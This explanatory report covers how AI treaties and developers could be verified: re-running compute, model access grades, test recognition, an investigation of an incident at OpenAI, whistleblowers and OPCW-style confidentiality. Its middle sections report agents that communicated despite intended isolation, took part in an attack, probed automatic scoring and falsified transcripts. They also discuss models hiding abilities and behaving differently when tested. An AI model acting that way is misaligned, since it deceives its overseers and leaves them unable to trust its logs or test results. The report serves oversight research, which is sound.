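The most direct way to check a reported job is to repeat part of it. This can be done on a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both the inspectors and the company have checked and that can analyse secret data without leaking it. The company would supply the code, the data and a checkpoint from the start of a randomly chosen stretch of training. The cluster would repeat that stretch, and the inspectors would learn whether the result matched the next checkpoint in the company's records.

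This would require only a small trusted cluster, not a second giant data center. In the illustration, 0.1% of the reported work is 1.5 × 10^22 operations. A cluster of 200 similar chips at 40% utilisation could repeat that much in a little over two days. It would need three weeks to repeat 1%.

An honest company's results may not match exactly. Computers round off numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and chips often change the order when they are busy. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model produced 80 different outputs from the same input over 1,000 runs, even though it was set to always choose the most likely next word.

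Inspectors can check inference by running the model again. A model normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so the company and the inspectors need to agree on the same random numbers. When researchers tried this, over 98% of the tokens matched. Their test could reliably detect within 300 tokens that a provider had secretly used a more compressed version of the model. Checking is also faster than producing the original answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

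Training is harder to repeat because small differences can build up from one step to the next. *OVIG* (2026) says exact repetition is difficult on developers' optimised systems, and proposes accepting differences within a measured range. The range has to be wide enough to allow honest variation but narrow enough to stop a dishonest company from using it to change the training. Exact repetition may become easier, since *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a system, Hawkeye, that exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. If that worked for whole training runs, inspectors could check the work without the same kind of chip.

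In 2026, several teams built systems that check selected parts of a computing job, but mainly for fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model and usually takes far less computation than training a new one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system that stores hashes of intermediate results as the job runs, then repeats chosen parts in a chip's protected area. The hashes stop the company from inventing suitable records after it learns what the inspectors want to check.

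The cryptographic proofs described earlier could make repeating the computation unnecessary, but they are currently far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues report an estimate that one such method would take about 41 days to prepare and prove a single 2,000-token answer.

Re-running a job can show that the reported work was real, but not that the chips did nothing else. It is more powerful when combined with compute accounting, because if the trusted cluster shows how fast a job can run, inspectors no longer have to accept the company's word about utilisation. They still have to allow for the difference in scale, since 20,000 chips spend more time waiting for each other than 200 do. A reproducible job can still be a cover for something else, so inspectors would also have to understand its code and data.

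The trusted cluster may be the hardest part to agree on, because both governments would have to let it handle their most valuable secrets. The software has a small precedent. Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic demonstrated how several parties could inspect the same code. But those three were cooperating voluntarily, and none had to assume that another was a hostile state.

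*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a MIRI working paper, proposes a system that engineers could quickly add to existing data centers. It would combine taps and hashes with random checks in a secure facility. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that different computers would repeat the same checks, so nobody would have to rely on a single machine. Cankaya writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers mostly agree that this combination of added devices and a separate cluster is the minimum worth building.

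### Six layers and their unsolved problems

Baker and colleagues group these tools into six layers. Three are technical: security features in chips, network taps, and physical sensors combined with re-running computations. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so inspection could still work if one failed. The layers are meant for rules on projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and the technical ones would be much less useful for checking small experiments.

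They drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and found a plausible way to address every problem they identified. But they expect states could probably get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on the following problems.

| Layer | Main problems still to solve |
|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Prove what code a chip ran and where the model and data were; check that a finished chip matches its design; develop open, well-tested security hardware and get it into leading chips |
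| Network taps | Tell from the traffic between chips whether a cluster did only the reported work; design or find suitable taps; build trusted clusters |
| Physical sensors and re-running | Recognise code and data that someone designed to pass a partial re-run; predict how fast a job should run and how much power it should use; develop suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures |

They also call for research funding, pilot projects and attempts by independent teams to break the proposed systems. In the 2026 experiments, researchers made a start on this testing by trying to fool their own detectors. But an outside team working for a government would have far more money and time.

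The six layers also partly depend on one another. Baker and colleagues expect both taps and sensors to need trusted clusters for the analysis. If two governments couldn't agree on how to build such a cluster, they could lose two of the three technical layers and would have to rely on the chips or on people.

### What is verifiable now and within five years

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data center computations if they adopted the rules today, but could after five years of serious effort. One way to do this would require special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centers and a jointly verified data center for confidential analysis, a version of the trusted cluster.

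They are more optimistic about agreements that don't require inspectors to know what a chip computed. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. Transfers of AI chips or knowledge about risks could also be verified, if the sender accepted the danger of misuse. A system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies cannot be verified today but might be in five years. For AI weapons, they expect verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited", because militaries would be reluctant to reveal how their mobile devices work.

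Harack and colleagues reached these conclusions under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could spread training over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms would quickly reduce the computing power needed, and that a treaty might have to cover even secret military work. These assumptions partly explain why they are less optimistic than AI Frontiers, which would give inspectors broad access to people and records. As Scher and Thiergart point out, more physical access can often make up for missing technology. A government that wanted to keep foreigners out of its labs would therefore have to wait for that technology to be developed.

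The five-year estimate also depends on which technology governments choose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that secure counters inside chips would take between five and a half and eight years to develop and spread. To verify rules on data centers within five years, governments would probably have to fit taps, sensors or guard processors to existing chips.

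## Tools for examining models, records and people

Chip counts and repeat runs can show how a company made a model, but they reveal much less about what the model can do and nothing about what the staff knew. To learn those things, inspectors need to test the model, read the company's records and talk to its staff.

### What each grade of model access reveals

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack. With the lowest grade of access, called black-box access, an inspector can only send the model questions and read its answers. One dangerous answer would disprove the claim, but even a hundred refusals would prove very little, because the developer may have trained the model to refuse questions it is able to answer.

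*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes ways a company can help inspectors find out what a model is able to do. The company can supply a "helpful-only" version, which it hasn't trained to refuse, and switch off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. It can also let inspectors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which can show whether the model was unable to solve a problem or held back a solution.

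Even then, the inspector can try only a tiny share of the possible questions, and a model doesn't always answer the same question in the same way. If it gives a dangerous answer one time in a thousand, an inspector who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. Grey-box access, the next grade, can include the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. The inspector can multiply these to calculate how likely a particular dangerous answer is, without waiting for the model to produce it. The result may still understate the danger, since the model could word the same advice in many other ways.

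Grey-box access can also let the inspector fine-tune the model on their own data. If a model fails every hacking test but hacks competently after a short round of training on hacking exercises, it probably had most of the ability already. Fine-tuning is one of the better ways to check a claim that a model lacks an ability. Charnock and colleagues consider it especially valuable for models that customers can modify themselves.

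White-box access lets an inspector see and change any of a model's internal activity while it computes an answer, and design new training procedures for it. For example, the inspector can look for internal patterns associated with lying, and may find dangerous abilities that questioning the model would miss. This access also increases the risk of theft. Token probabilities alone can help an evaluator work out a model's size, and an evaluator with white-box access might reconstruct some of its weights.

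Checkpoints let an inspector test earlier versions of a model. If the finished model fails the hacking tests but a checkpoint from a month earlier passed them, the company may have removed the ability or only taught the model to hide it. Either way, the inspector knows which month of training to investigate.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, source code, logs and company documents. These help an inspector decide what to test. Large amounts of hacking material in the training data would be a good reason to test for hacking, whatever the company's own results were. A full internal test report might also show that the company had tested the model only with its safeguards on, which made it look less dangerous than it was. Companies sometimes offer much less. Charnock and colleagues note that in one earlier evaluation,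 OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results.

Inspectors also need time to use their access. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed. A few days of deep access may therefore be less useful than a month with an ordinary interface.

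### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. It may also underperform to appear less capable, or misbehave because it treats the situation as a simulation without consequences. The inspector's tests would then not show how the model behaves in use, which is what the public needs to know.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify them. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The researchers then calculated the AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.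 The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

The models could recognise many tests when asked to, but these scores don't measure whether they do so unprompted or whether recognising a test changes their behaviour. The models may have relied partly on writing style, since which model wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like the real conversations seemed. The researchers corrected for some of this.

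Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers made models more or less likely to treat a situation as a test by changing their internal activity. This affected safety-related behaviour, but in different directions in different models. In another experiment, adding or removing remarks about being tested from the written reasoning of openly available models had little effect on their answers.

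Anthropic did a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that suppressing the internal signs of test recognition modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic says that the internal activity of its later model Sonnet 5 largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have been modest so far. These results are somewhat reassuring about the models Anthropic has tested, but an inspector would still want to repeat the experiment on each new model, which requires white-box access.

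Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to detect whether it recognizes a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an alignment test in which Claude Opus 4.7 remarked on being evaluated in about 9% of transcripts. The true rate of recognition may be much higher, because models don't always mention it, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and that test recognition limits what can be concluded from its alignment tests.

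Training records can help an inspector work out why a model passes a test. When OpenAI and Apollo trained models not to scheme, covert behaviour fell, but the models also became more aware of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* points out that this awareness may explain part of the improvement. With checkpoints, an inspector can see whether awareness rose as covert behaviour fell. Li and colleagues report, for example, that Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from remarking on tests 20% of the time to 80% during training. If a model's safety scores rose over the same stretch, the inspector would have good reason to doubt them. The training data would also show whether the company had trained the model on tasks closely resembling the tests.

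Developers use unreleased models for their own work, and logs of that use record what a model did on real tasks. An inspector could compare how often the model broke rules on those tasks with how often it did so in tests. A large gap would suggest that the tests were misleading. Logs can't replace tests, though, because a model that would do something terrible in a rare situation may never have encountered that situation in internal use.

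Because so much of this evidence lies outside the finished model, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues for assessing a whole company periodically. METR considers this much more promising for finding risks from misalignment than the current practice of assessing a single model at its public release.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood Research tried to reconstruct the Hugging Face incident from OpenAI's records, without being able to question the main model involved. Evaluators usually have access to a model but few records of what it has done.

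The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to answer, including which models took part, what instructions they had and how their reasoning developed. OpenAI asked for one of these, which was whether the design of the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July.

On the first visit, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and full reasoning. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion that it already knew to look for. On the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the agents' main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

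The extra records and conversations changed their understanding. They had thought one frequent term meant a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to find out how the company had assembled the datasets. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

To estimate how much was missing, they chose 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that their set covered a bit over 90% of all agent activity on the board. Other inspectors could use this method whenever two sets of records cover the same events. However, the check can't reveal an event that is missing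 from both sets, and OpenAI supplied both here.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them all once. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed other agents. This used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, which also raised the investigators' limit on the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

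The agents chose excerpts for the investigators to read and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked this work as far as they could, but often had to rely on it because the excerpts made little sense without much more context.

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI said it had never intended to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. METR also found that the test had contributed, because many of its tasks were unintentionally impossible.

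METR could explain much of what had happened, but it could not check whether the research model would do the same again, because OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. The agreement also did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. Regulators would need those answers before deciding whether the company could safely continue.

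The agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. The cases METR found were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, by which time agents probably had the means to alter it, though METR thought significant alteration was unlikely. Inspectors who rely on logs need to protect them from the models as well as from the company, ideally by storing copies where neither can change them.

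METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. It also admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

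### Interviews and whistleblowers

Logs may show that a company skipped a safety test without showing who decided to skip it or why, but an inspector can ask employees. If the company has agreed on a false explanation, several employees have to give it consistently, even when asked for details they haven't prepared. If the inspector interviews them separately about when and why the company stopped a training run, for example, they might give three different dates and two different reasons.

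Baker and colleagues suggest limiting interviews to a narrow, agreed range of questions, because a conversation about a training run can easily reveal how the company trains its models. Inspectors would learn more if they could reliably tell when someone was lying, but the paper does not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments and others could abuse them.

Whistleblowers can only reveal violations they know about. An engineer who works on a large training run may not know that the company left it out of its report to the inspectors. Baker and colleagues therefore propose letting employees confidentially read some of their employer's declarations, which would let the engineer see that the run was missing.

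Employees also need a safe way to report what they know. Under OpenAI's contracts with its evaluators, the company can learn about a conversation before it happens. Baker and colleagues propose that employees meet inspectors regularly in person. If everyone has these meetings, nobody attracts suspicion by going. They also suggest anonymous reports and financial rewards. In a small team, though, the details that make an anonymous report convincing may also reveal its author to colleagues.

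MIRI's draft treaty has unusually strong whistleblower protections. They cover employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and public officials who report violations in good faith, as well as relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk. Countries would have to prevent reprisals, including dismissal, blacklisting, prosecution, visa cancellation and violence. Any non-disclosure clause that forbade such reports would be void. The treaty's inspectorate would run secure channels that accept anonymous reports, and revealing a whistleblower's identity without authorisation would violate the treaty.

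The draft would also oblige countries to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, supply travel documents and coordinate a safe journey. These measures matter most to people who report their own government. A company employee can hope that a court will enforce the ban on reprisals, but a technician at a secret military data center would have to rely on the state they had accused to protect them. Asylum would protect the technician much better, provided they can leave the country before the authorities identify them.

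Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but call their effectiveness "unclear". Effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Public lists of contributors name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft staff), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as people who build and maintain data centers.

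Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is 94% if 287 people know, but only 18% if 20 do. In practice, a government or company that planned to cheat would choose the 20 for their loyalty and watch them closely, so the chance would be even lower. Whistleblowers are therefore much more likely to expose a violation that involves a whole company than one confined to a small secret team.

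Automation may shrink these teams further. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, including managers and data center workers, even if AI takes over all the engineering. They also mention that companies could be required to train these AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A company could remove that training, but whoever removed it could become a whistleblower.

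Interviews and whistleblowers also make it harder to evade the technical tools, because whoever swaps a chip, disables a sensor or writes the software that falsifies a log could reveal it. One specialist in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chip maker would normally know about a change to an existing design, because changes require several approvals and leave a paper trail.

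### Inspectors and the software that reads for them

An inspector has to notice when an engineer's explanation makes no technical sense, and anyone who can do that could probably get a job at a frontier developer. An AI inspectorate would find it hard to compete on pay. In the salaries that Andersson Sundén and colleagues compare, even the best-paid arms inspectors earn only about a quarter of the lowest salary for senior AI engineers. Arms-control bodies recruit more easily because the fields they hire from have few private employers.

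Pay scales seem to be a bigger obstacle to closing the gap than the total cost. Paying a hundred inspectors $500,000 each, the bottom of the engineers' range, would cost $50 million a year. That is less than the $71 million in commitments that METR announced for six months of its work. But an international body might find it politically difficult to pay its inspectors several times as much as its other staff.

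Keeping inspectors is another problem. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say this already causes a brain drain. An inspectorate of 100 people with the same rule would have to replace about 14 every year and vet each newcomer for spying risks. The rule could also make inspectors less independent, because they may hesitate to write a damning report about a company that is their obvious next employer. Banning them from such jobs for a few years after they leave would reduce that temptation but make recruitment even harder. AI knowledge goes out of date quickly, so some turnover would be useful, but an AI inspectorate would probably do better to retrain good inspectors than to dismiss them after seven years.

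AI can do some of the work that inspectorates lack the staff to do. Nuclear inspectors already use software to sort through public information. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes an IAEA database that automatically collects news, scientific papers, social media posts and other material twice a day. The software tags each item and ranks it by likely relevance. An analyst then confirms or discards each item and corrects the tags, which takes five minutes to an hour a day.

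That routine works because a person can quickly judge whether an article is about uranium enrichment. At OpenAI, the investigators often couldn't judge an AI agent's conclusion without reading far more than they had time for. Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

The choice of model made this worse, because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident it was helping to investigate. METR found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and once failed to make clear that a plainly deceptive act was deceptive. METR noticed no specific case of the model lying, but wasn't confident that it would have detected one. The investigators also depended on OpenAI, which had to switch off the model's cybersecurity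 filters because they interfered with the analysis.

Human inspectors need to check what the software dismisses as well as what it flags. They could read a random sample of the excerpts in which it found nothing. But if they read 100 and found no violation, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of the dismissed excerpts contained one, which could still be nearly 30,000 out of a million. As with random checks of network traffic, they could easily miss a single crucial item, such as a message in which a manager cancelled a safety test.

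A better check would be to hide known violations among the records and count how many the software finds. The software might recognise these as tests, as models recognise safety tests, so inspectors should base the planted violations on real cases and make them hard to distinguish from the other records. Inspectors could also have a second model, from a different developer, read the same records. This would make them less dependent on the company under inspection, but they would have to persuade the company to let a competitor's model read its secrets.

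## Protecting secrets and equipment during an inspection

Inspectors with the access described so far could harm an honest company in three ways. They could copy its model weights or methods. They could follow every rule during the visit and leak what they learned afterwards. They could damage or interrupt running systems, on purpose or by accident.

Weights are easier to protect than methods because they take up so much space. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte. If the inspectors' only outside connection carried one megabit a second, it would take them about 93 days to send the model, but only about a second to send a 20,000-word report. A company can therefore make weights very hard to smuggle out by restricting connections and storage devices. But a better training method may fit in a few sentences that an inspector can remember, so the company has to keep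 the method out of sight or trust the inspector.

### Managed access in a chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this problem through managed access. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires the host of a challenge inspection to allow as much access as it can, but lets it protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays that show data. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present, so that inspectors don't learn the recipe for a commercial product. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of inspecting them all. In exceptional cases, it may let only individual inspectors into part of the site.

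In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hid is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

Hiding too much from inspectors can backfire. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for companies facing routine inspections, warns that using managed access as a matter of course will arouse suspicion and lead to more requests for information. If inspectors can't see enough to rule out production of the most dangerous chemicals, they may record an "uncertainty". That finding suggests to every member state that the country isn't complying, and the company can face prosecution.

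### The same measures in an AI lab

Covers would work fairly well in a data center. A company could hide its network layout while inspectors counted chips, and uncover the serial numbers on racks the inspectors picked at random. Hiding the layout fails if the layout is evidence, since the cables between chips can suggest whether a cluster was built for training.

Logging off computers is a much worse idea. Chemical inspectors who can't read a screen can still examine the tanks and pipes, but in an AI lab the only evidence of a violation may be a log or checkpoint on a computer. A better rule would require the company to preserve a copy of the disputed records and immediately give the inspectors a hash of it. While the two sides argued about who may read the copy, the inspectors could use the hash to detect any changes to it. The hash wouldn't reveal anything the company had deleted earlier.

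Yes-or-no results suit rules with a clear limit. A trusted cluster could report whether a training run exceeded 10^24 operations without revealing the code. Such results are less suited to finding dangerous code, because nobody has a list of it comparable to the list of substances chemists test for. Inspectors could also work out the exact size of a run by asking about one limit after another, since twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one possibility among about a million. An agreement would have to cap the number of questions as well as restrict the answers.

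Random selection could apply to folders and message threads as well as rooms. The UK guide already extends it to filing cabinets and to documents that the company may edit first. But if the evidence of a skipped safety test is in one of 200 folders and inspectors may open 20, they have a 10% chance of finding it. They also need to be sure the company's list of folders is complete.

A company could let a single inspector read its most sensitive code. This limits how many people know the secret, but nobody else can check the inspector's judgment, and an intelligence service has to recruit only one person. Two inspectors from different countries would be safer.

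Because so many of these measures can hide the evidence itself, the duty to answer the suspicion another way matters even more in an AI lab. A company that withholds its training code could allow part of the training run to be repeated on a trusted cluster. If it withholds messages about a safety test, it could supply the raw results and let inspectors question the engineer who ran it. But if managers are suspected of knowingly ignoring a danger, there may be no good substitute for their messages. An AI agreement should therefore state what happens if a company makes an honest effort and still can't answer the suspicion. The chemical inspectors' "uncertainty" is a good model, because it lets inspectors avoid either clearing the company or declaring it guilty.

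### Reading rooms and computers both sides trust

The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) allows chemical plants to keep process diagrams, site plans and customer lists on site in most inspections, and inspectors can consult them there during the visit. An AI company could similarly set up a reading room, where inspectors would read code, logs and messages on the company's computers, without phones, storage devices or an outside connection. The summer pilot at OpenAI resembled this arrangement in one respect, as the evaluators' devices never left the building.

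A company could set up a reading room within days. But the company would control the computers, so it could watch what the inspectors searched for and work out what they suspected. It could also show them altered records. The inspectors would also see the company's methods directly.

A trusted cluster would avoid most of this exposure, since inspectors would receive only the agreed results and neither side would control the computers. However, both sides would have to approve the analysis in advance. An inspector who noticed something odd in a reading room could open another file, but on a cluster they might have to negotiate a new program first. The cluster also requires technology that isn't ready, and a badly designed program could leak secrets through its results.

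It makes sense to use both a trusted cluster and a reading room. Weights and training data belong on the cluster, because inspectors rarely need to look at them directly and a leak would be very damaging. A person has to understand messages and test reports in context, so those belong in the reading room. The inspectors' notes need protection too. At British chemical plants, inspectors get a lockable room and seal it whenever they leave.

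### What the Confidentiality Annex protects

The chemical convention also controls what happens to information after inspectors have it. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires the organisation to collect only the minimum it needs. Staff may see confidential information only if their work requires it. Inspectors may not record unrelated information they learn by accident, and their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. As far as possible, the OPCW must store information in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant it came from.

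The OPCW's policy adds three grades of secrecy, called Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected. The grade depends on how much damage a disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give someone. A state chooses the grade for the information it supplies, but may not use secrecy to conceal a violation. The OPCW must record each time a staff member gets access to material containing confidential information.

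An AI inspectorate could easily adopt the grades and access records. Hiding a company's name would achieve little, because there are so few frontier developers that an expert could often guess which one a report described. The rule about relevant facts would cause arguments. If a treaty limited how quickly models could improve, a company's best new training method would be both relevant to compliance and one of its most valuable secrets.

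If the Director-General sees enough evidence that someone has broken the confidentiality rules, the annex requires an investigation. Staff who broke the rules face disciplinary measures, and in serious cases the Director-General may waive their immunity so that a court can try them. A separate commission handles disputes over breaches that involve both a state and the OPCW. It has 20 members and has practised on a simulated case, according to the OPCW (2018).

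The OPCW isn't liable for breaches by its staff. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reported that American chemical companies wanted a simple way to claim compensation, and might want their own government to pay for damage caused by international inspectors. The government would have had to accept that liability voluntarily. Frontier AI developers would have a stronger reason to ask for compensation, because one leaked copy of a model could cost them far more than most chemical recipes are worth. A treaty without a compensation fund would leave them to bear the risk of an inspection that benefits everyone else.

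### American limits on data and samples

The United States added its own protections when it put the convention into domestic law. Under Section 6724 of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, inspections may not extend to research, financial, pricing, patent or personnel data, among other things, unless the convention requires it.

If Congress copied this list into a law on AI inspections, companies could withhold much of what inspectors need. Training logs and the results of safety tests are arguably research data, and a record of who worked on a secret project might count as personnel data. The exception for whatever the treaty requires could solve the problem, but only if the treaty named these records explicitly. If it only gave inspectors a right to "relevant information", companies would have a good argument for withholding their research.

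Section 6724 also forbids sending samples to laboratories outside the United States, and lets the owner or operator of a site decide who collects them. The OPCW requires two accredited laboratories to analyse a sample independently. The United States has had two of its own, so it could meet this requirement without sending samples abroad, but its laboratories would then be judging evidence from an inspection of their own country. Britain also prefers to keep analysis on site or nearby, but its guide allows samples to go to OPCW laboratories if there is no alternative.

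For an AI lab, the equivalent rule would stop checkpoints from leaving the country. This is reasonable because nobody can be sure of getting back every copy of a model. But the trusted cluster would then have to be in the inspected country, within reach of its intelligence services, and foreign inspectors would need strong evidence that nobody had tampered with it. If the company's staff copied the checkpoint, inspectors would also need a hash recorded earlier to check that they had received the right one.

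American law also bars employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from accompanying chemical inspectors, although an FBI agent must accompany them on most visits. The law doesn't give a reason for the ban, but it lets a plant manager admit the inspectors without also admitting officials who might fine the company for something else. A similar ban would be useful in an AI law, where it could keep out competition and tax officials.

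### Inspectors as a security risk

The convention's ban on inspectors from the accusing or accused state makes it harder for an accuser to use a challenge inspection for spying. The ban would not help under Whole-Lab Inspection, where every foreign inspector would come from the rival state. Inspectors from third countries might be more acceptable, but many people with the right experience have worked for American or Chinese companies, and an inspector of any nationality could secretly work for someone else.

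The inspected state therefore has reason to vet the inspectors itself. The Confidentiality Annex requires the OPCW to notify a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities there. The US president can object to an inspector without review by any court, and when deciding whether to object must give great weight to a reasonable belief that the person would endanger national security or the country's "economic well-being".

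The economic test would be far too broad for AI. An inspector who understands a new training method could also take it to a competitor, so a government could use the test to reject every competent candidate. An AI treaty could limit how many inspectors a state may reject and require it to reject them when the inspectorate proposes its list, not when a team is on its way. The Chemical Weapons Convention already bars a state from removing an approved inspector from a team once the state has received notice of the visit.

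Former inspectors are harder to control. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and the annex forbids them to disclose confidential information even after that, but it doesn't forbid them to work for a competitor of a company they inspected. This would be a serious gap for AI, because a former inspector could help a new employer without showing anyone a document, for example by steering colleagues away from an experiment that had already failed at an inspected lab.

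AI changes so quickly that even a one- or two-year ban on working for AI companies would cover much of the period in which an inspector's knowledge was valuable. To make the job attractive, the inspectorate would probably have to pay former inspectors during the ban. If 14 inspectors left each year, as in the earlier example of 100 inspectors with seven-year terms, paying each $500,000 for a one-year ban would cost $7 million a year, which seems small compared with the value of the secrets it would protect.

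### Recorded leaks and spying

Inspectorates have leaked secrets despite strict rules. In May 2019 a website published an internal assessment of two gas cylinders found after the attack in Douma, Syria. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), outside investigators interviewed 29 people and found that one inspector had recruited university professors to help with the assessment, falsely telling them that the OPCW had engaged them. He gave them a USB drive containing Highly Protected information and exchanged drafts with them through his personal Gmail account. He also showed the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

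A second inspector kept discussing confidential details with OPCW staff after his contract ended. Both inspectors refused to cooperate, and the investigators couldn't find out who had passed the assessment to the website. The OPCW responded with more training, annual declarations by staff and a review of its rules.

The OPCW's account of this secrecy breach concerns two people whose work or letters challenged its findings. The case shows that a signed secrecy agreement does little to stop someone determined to break it, although it doesn't involve the theft of industrial secrets. An AI inspectorate could block USB drives and personal email on its computers. It should also let inspectors attach a dissenting opinion to a report, because people who think their employer is ignoring the truth may feel justified in leaking it.

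The best-known case of spying through inspections comes from Iraq. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in UN inspection teams to listen to the Iraqi military, without the knowledge of the UN body in charge. A state's spies may therefore exploit an inspection even if the inspectorate is honest. This risk is especially worrying for AI, because inspectors would need to bring or install a lot of equipment.

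### Equipment that neither side trusts

OPCW inspectors arrive in Britain with their equipment in sealed bags. A British technical adviser and one of the inspectors check the equipment against an approved list. At the plant, the inspectors don't operate any of the company's equipment, and company staff take any samples while the inspectors watch. Before the team leaves, British officials check that the inspectors have erased all computer hard drives and aren't taking any documents without the company's full consent.

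A list would help much less in an AI lab, because an altered laptop can look exactly like an approved one. It would be better for inspectors to bring ten identical devices and let the company choose five to take apart. If one device contained hidden spying equipment, the company would have a 50% chance of choosing it, and it would be certain to choose at least one if six or more did. The company would still have to recognise the spying equipment, which can be very difficult with a modern chip, so inspectors should use the simplest devices that can do the job.

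A company may worry that permanent monitoring equipment installed by inspectors contains hidden transmitters, while inspectors may worry that equipment installed by the company will give false readings. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1993 that monitoring systems in chemical plants might be vulnerable to tampering and deception. To address both concerns, company technicians could install a device that both sides had examined, while inspectors watched and then sealed it. The device should be able to send readings but not receive commands, so that nobody could use it to control the data center.

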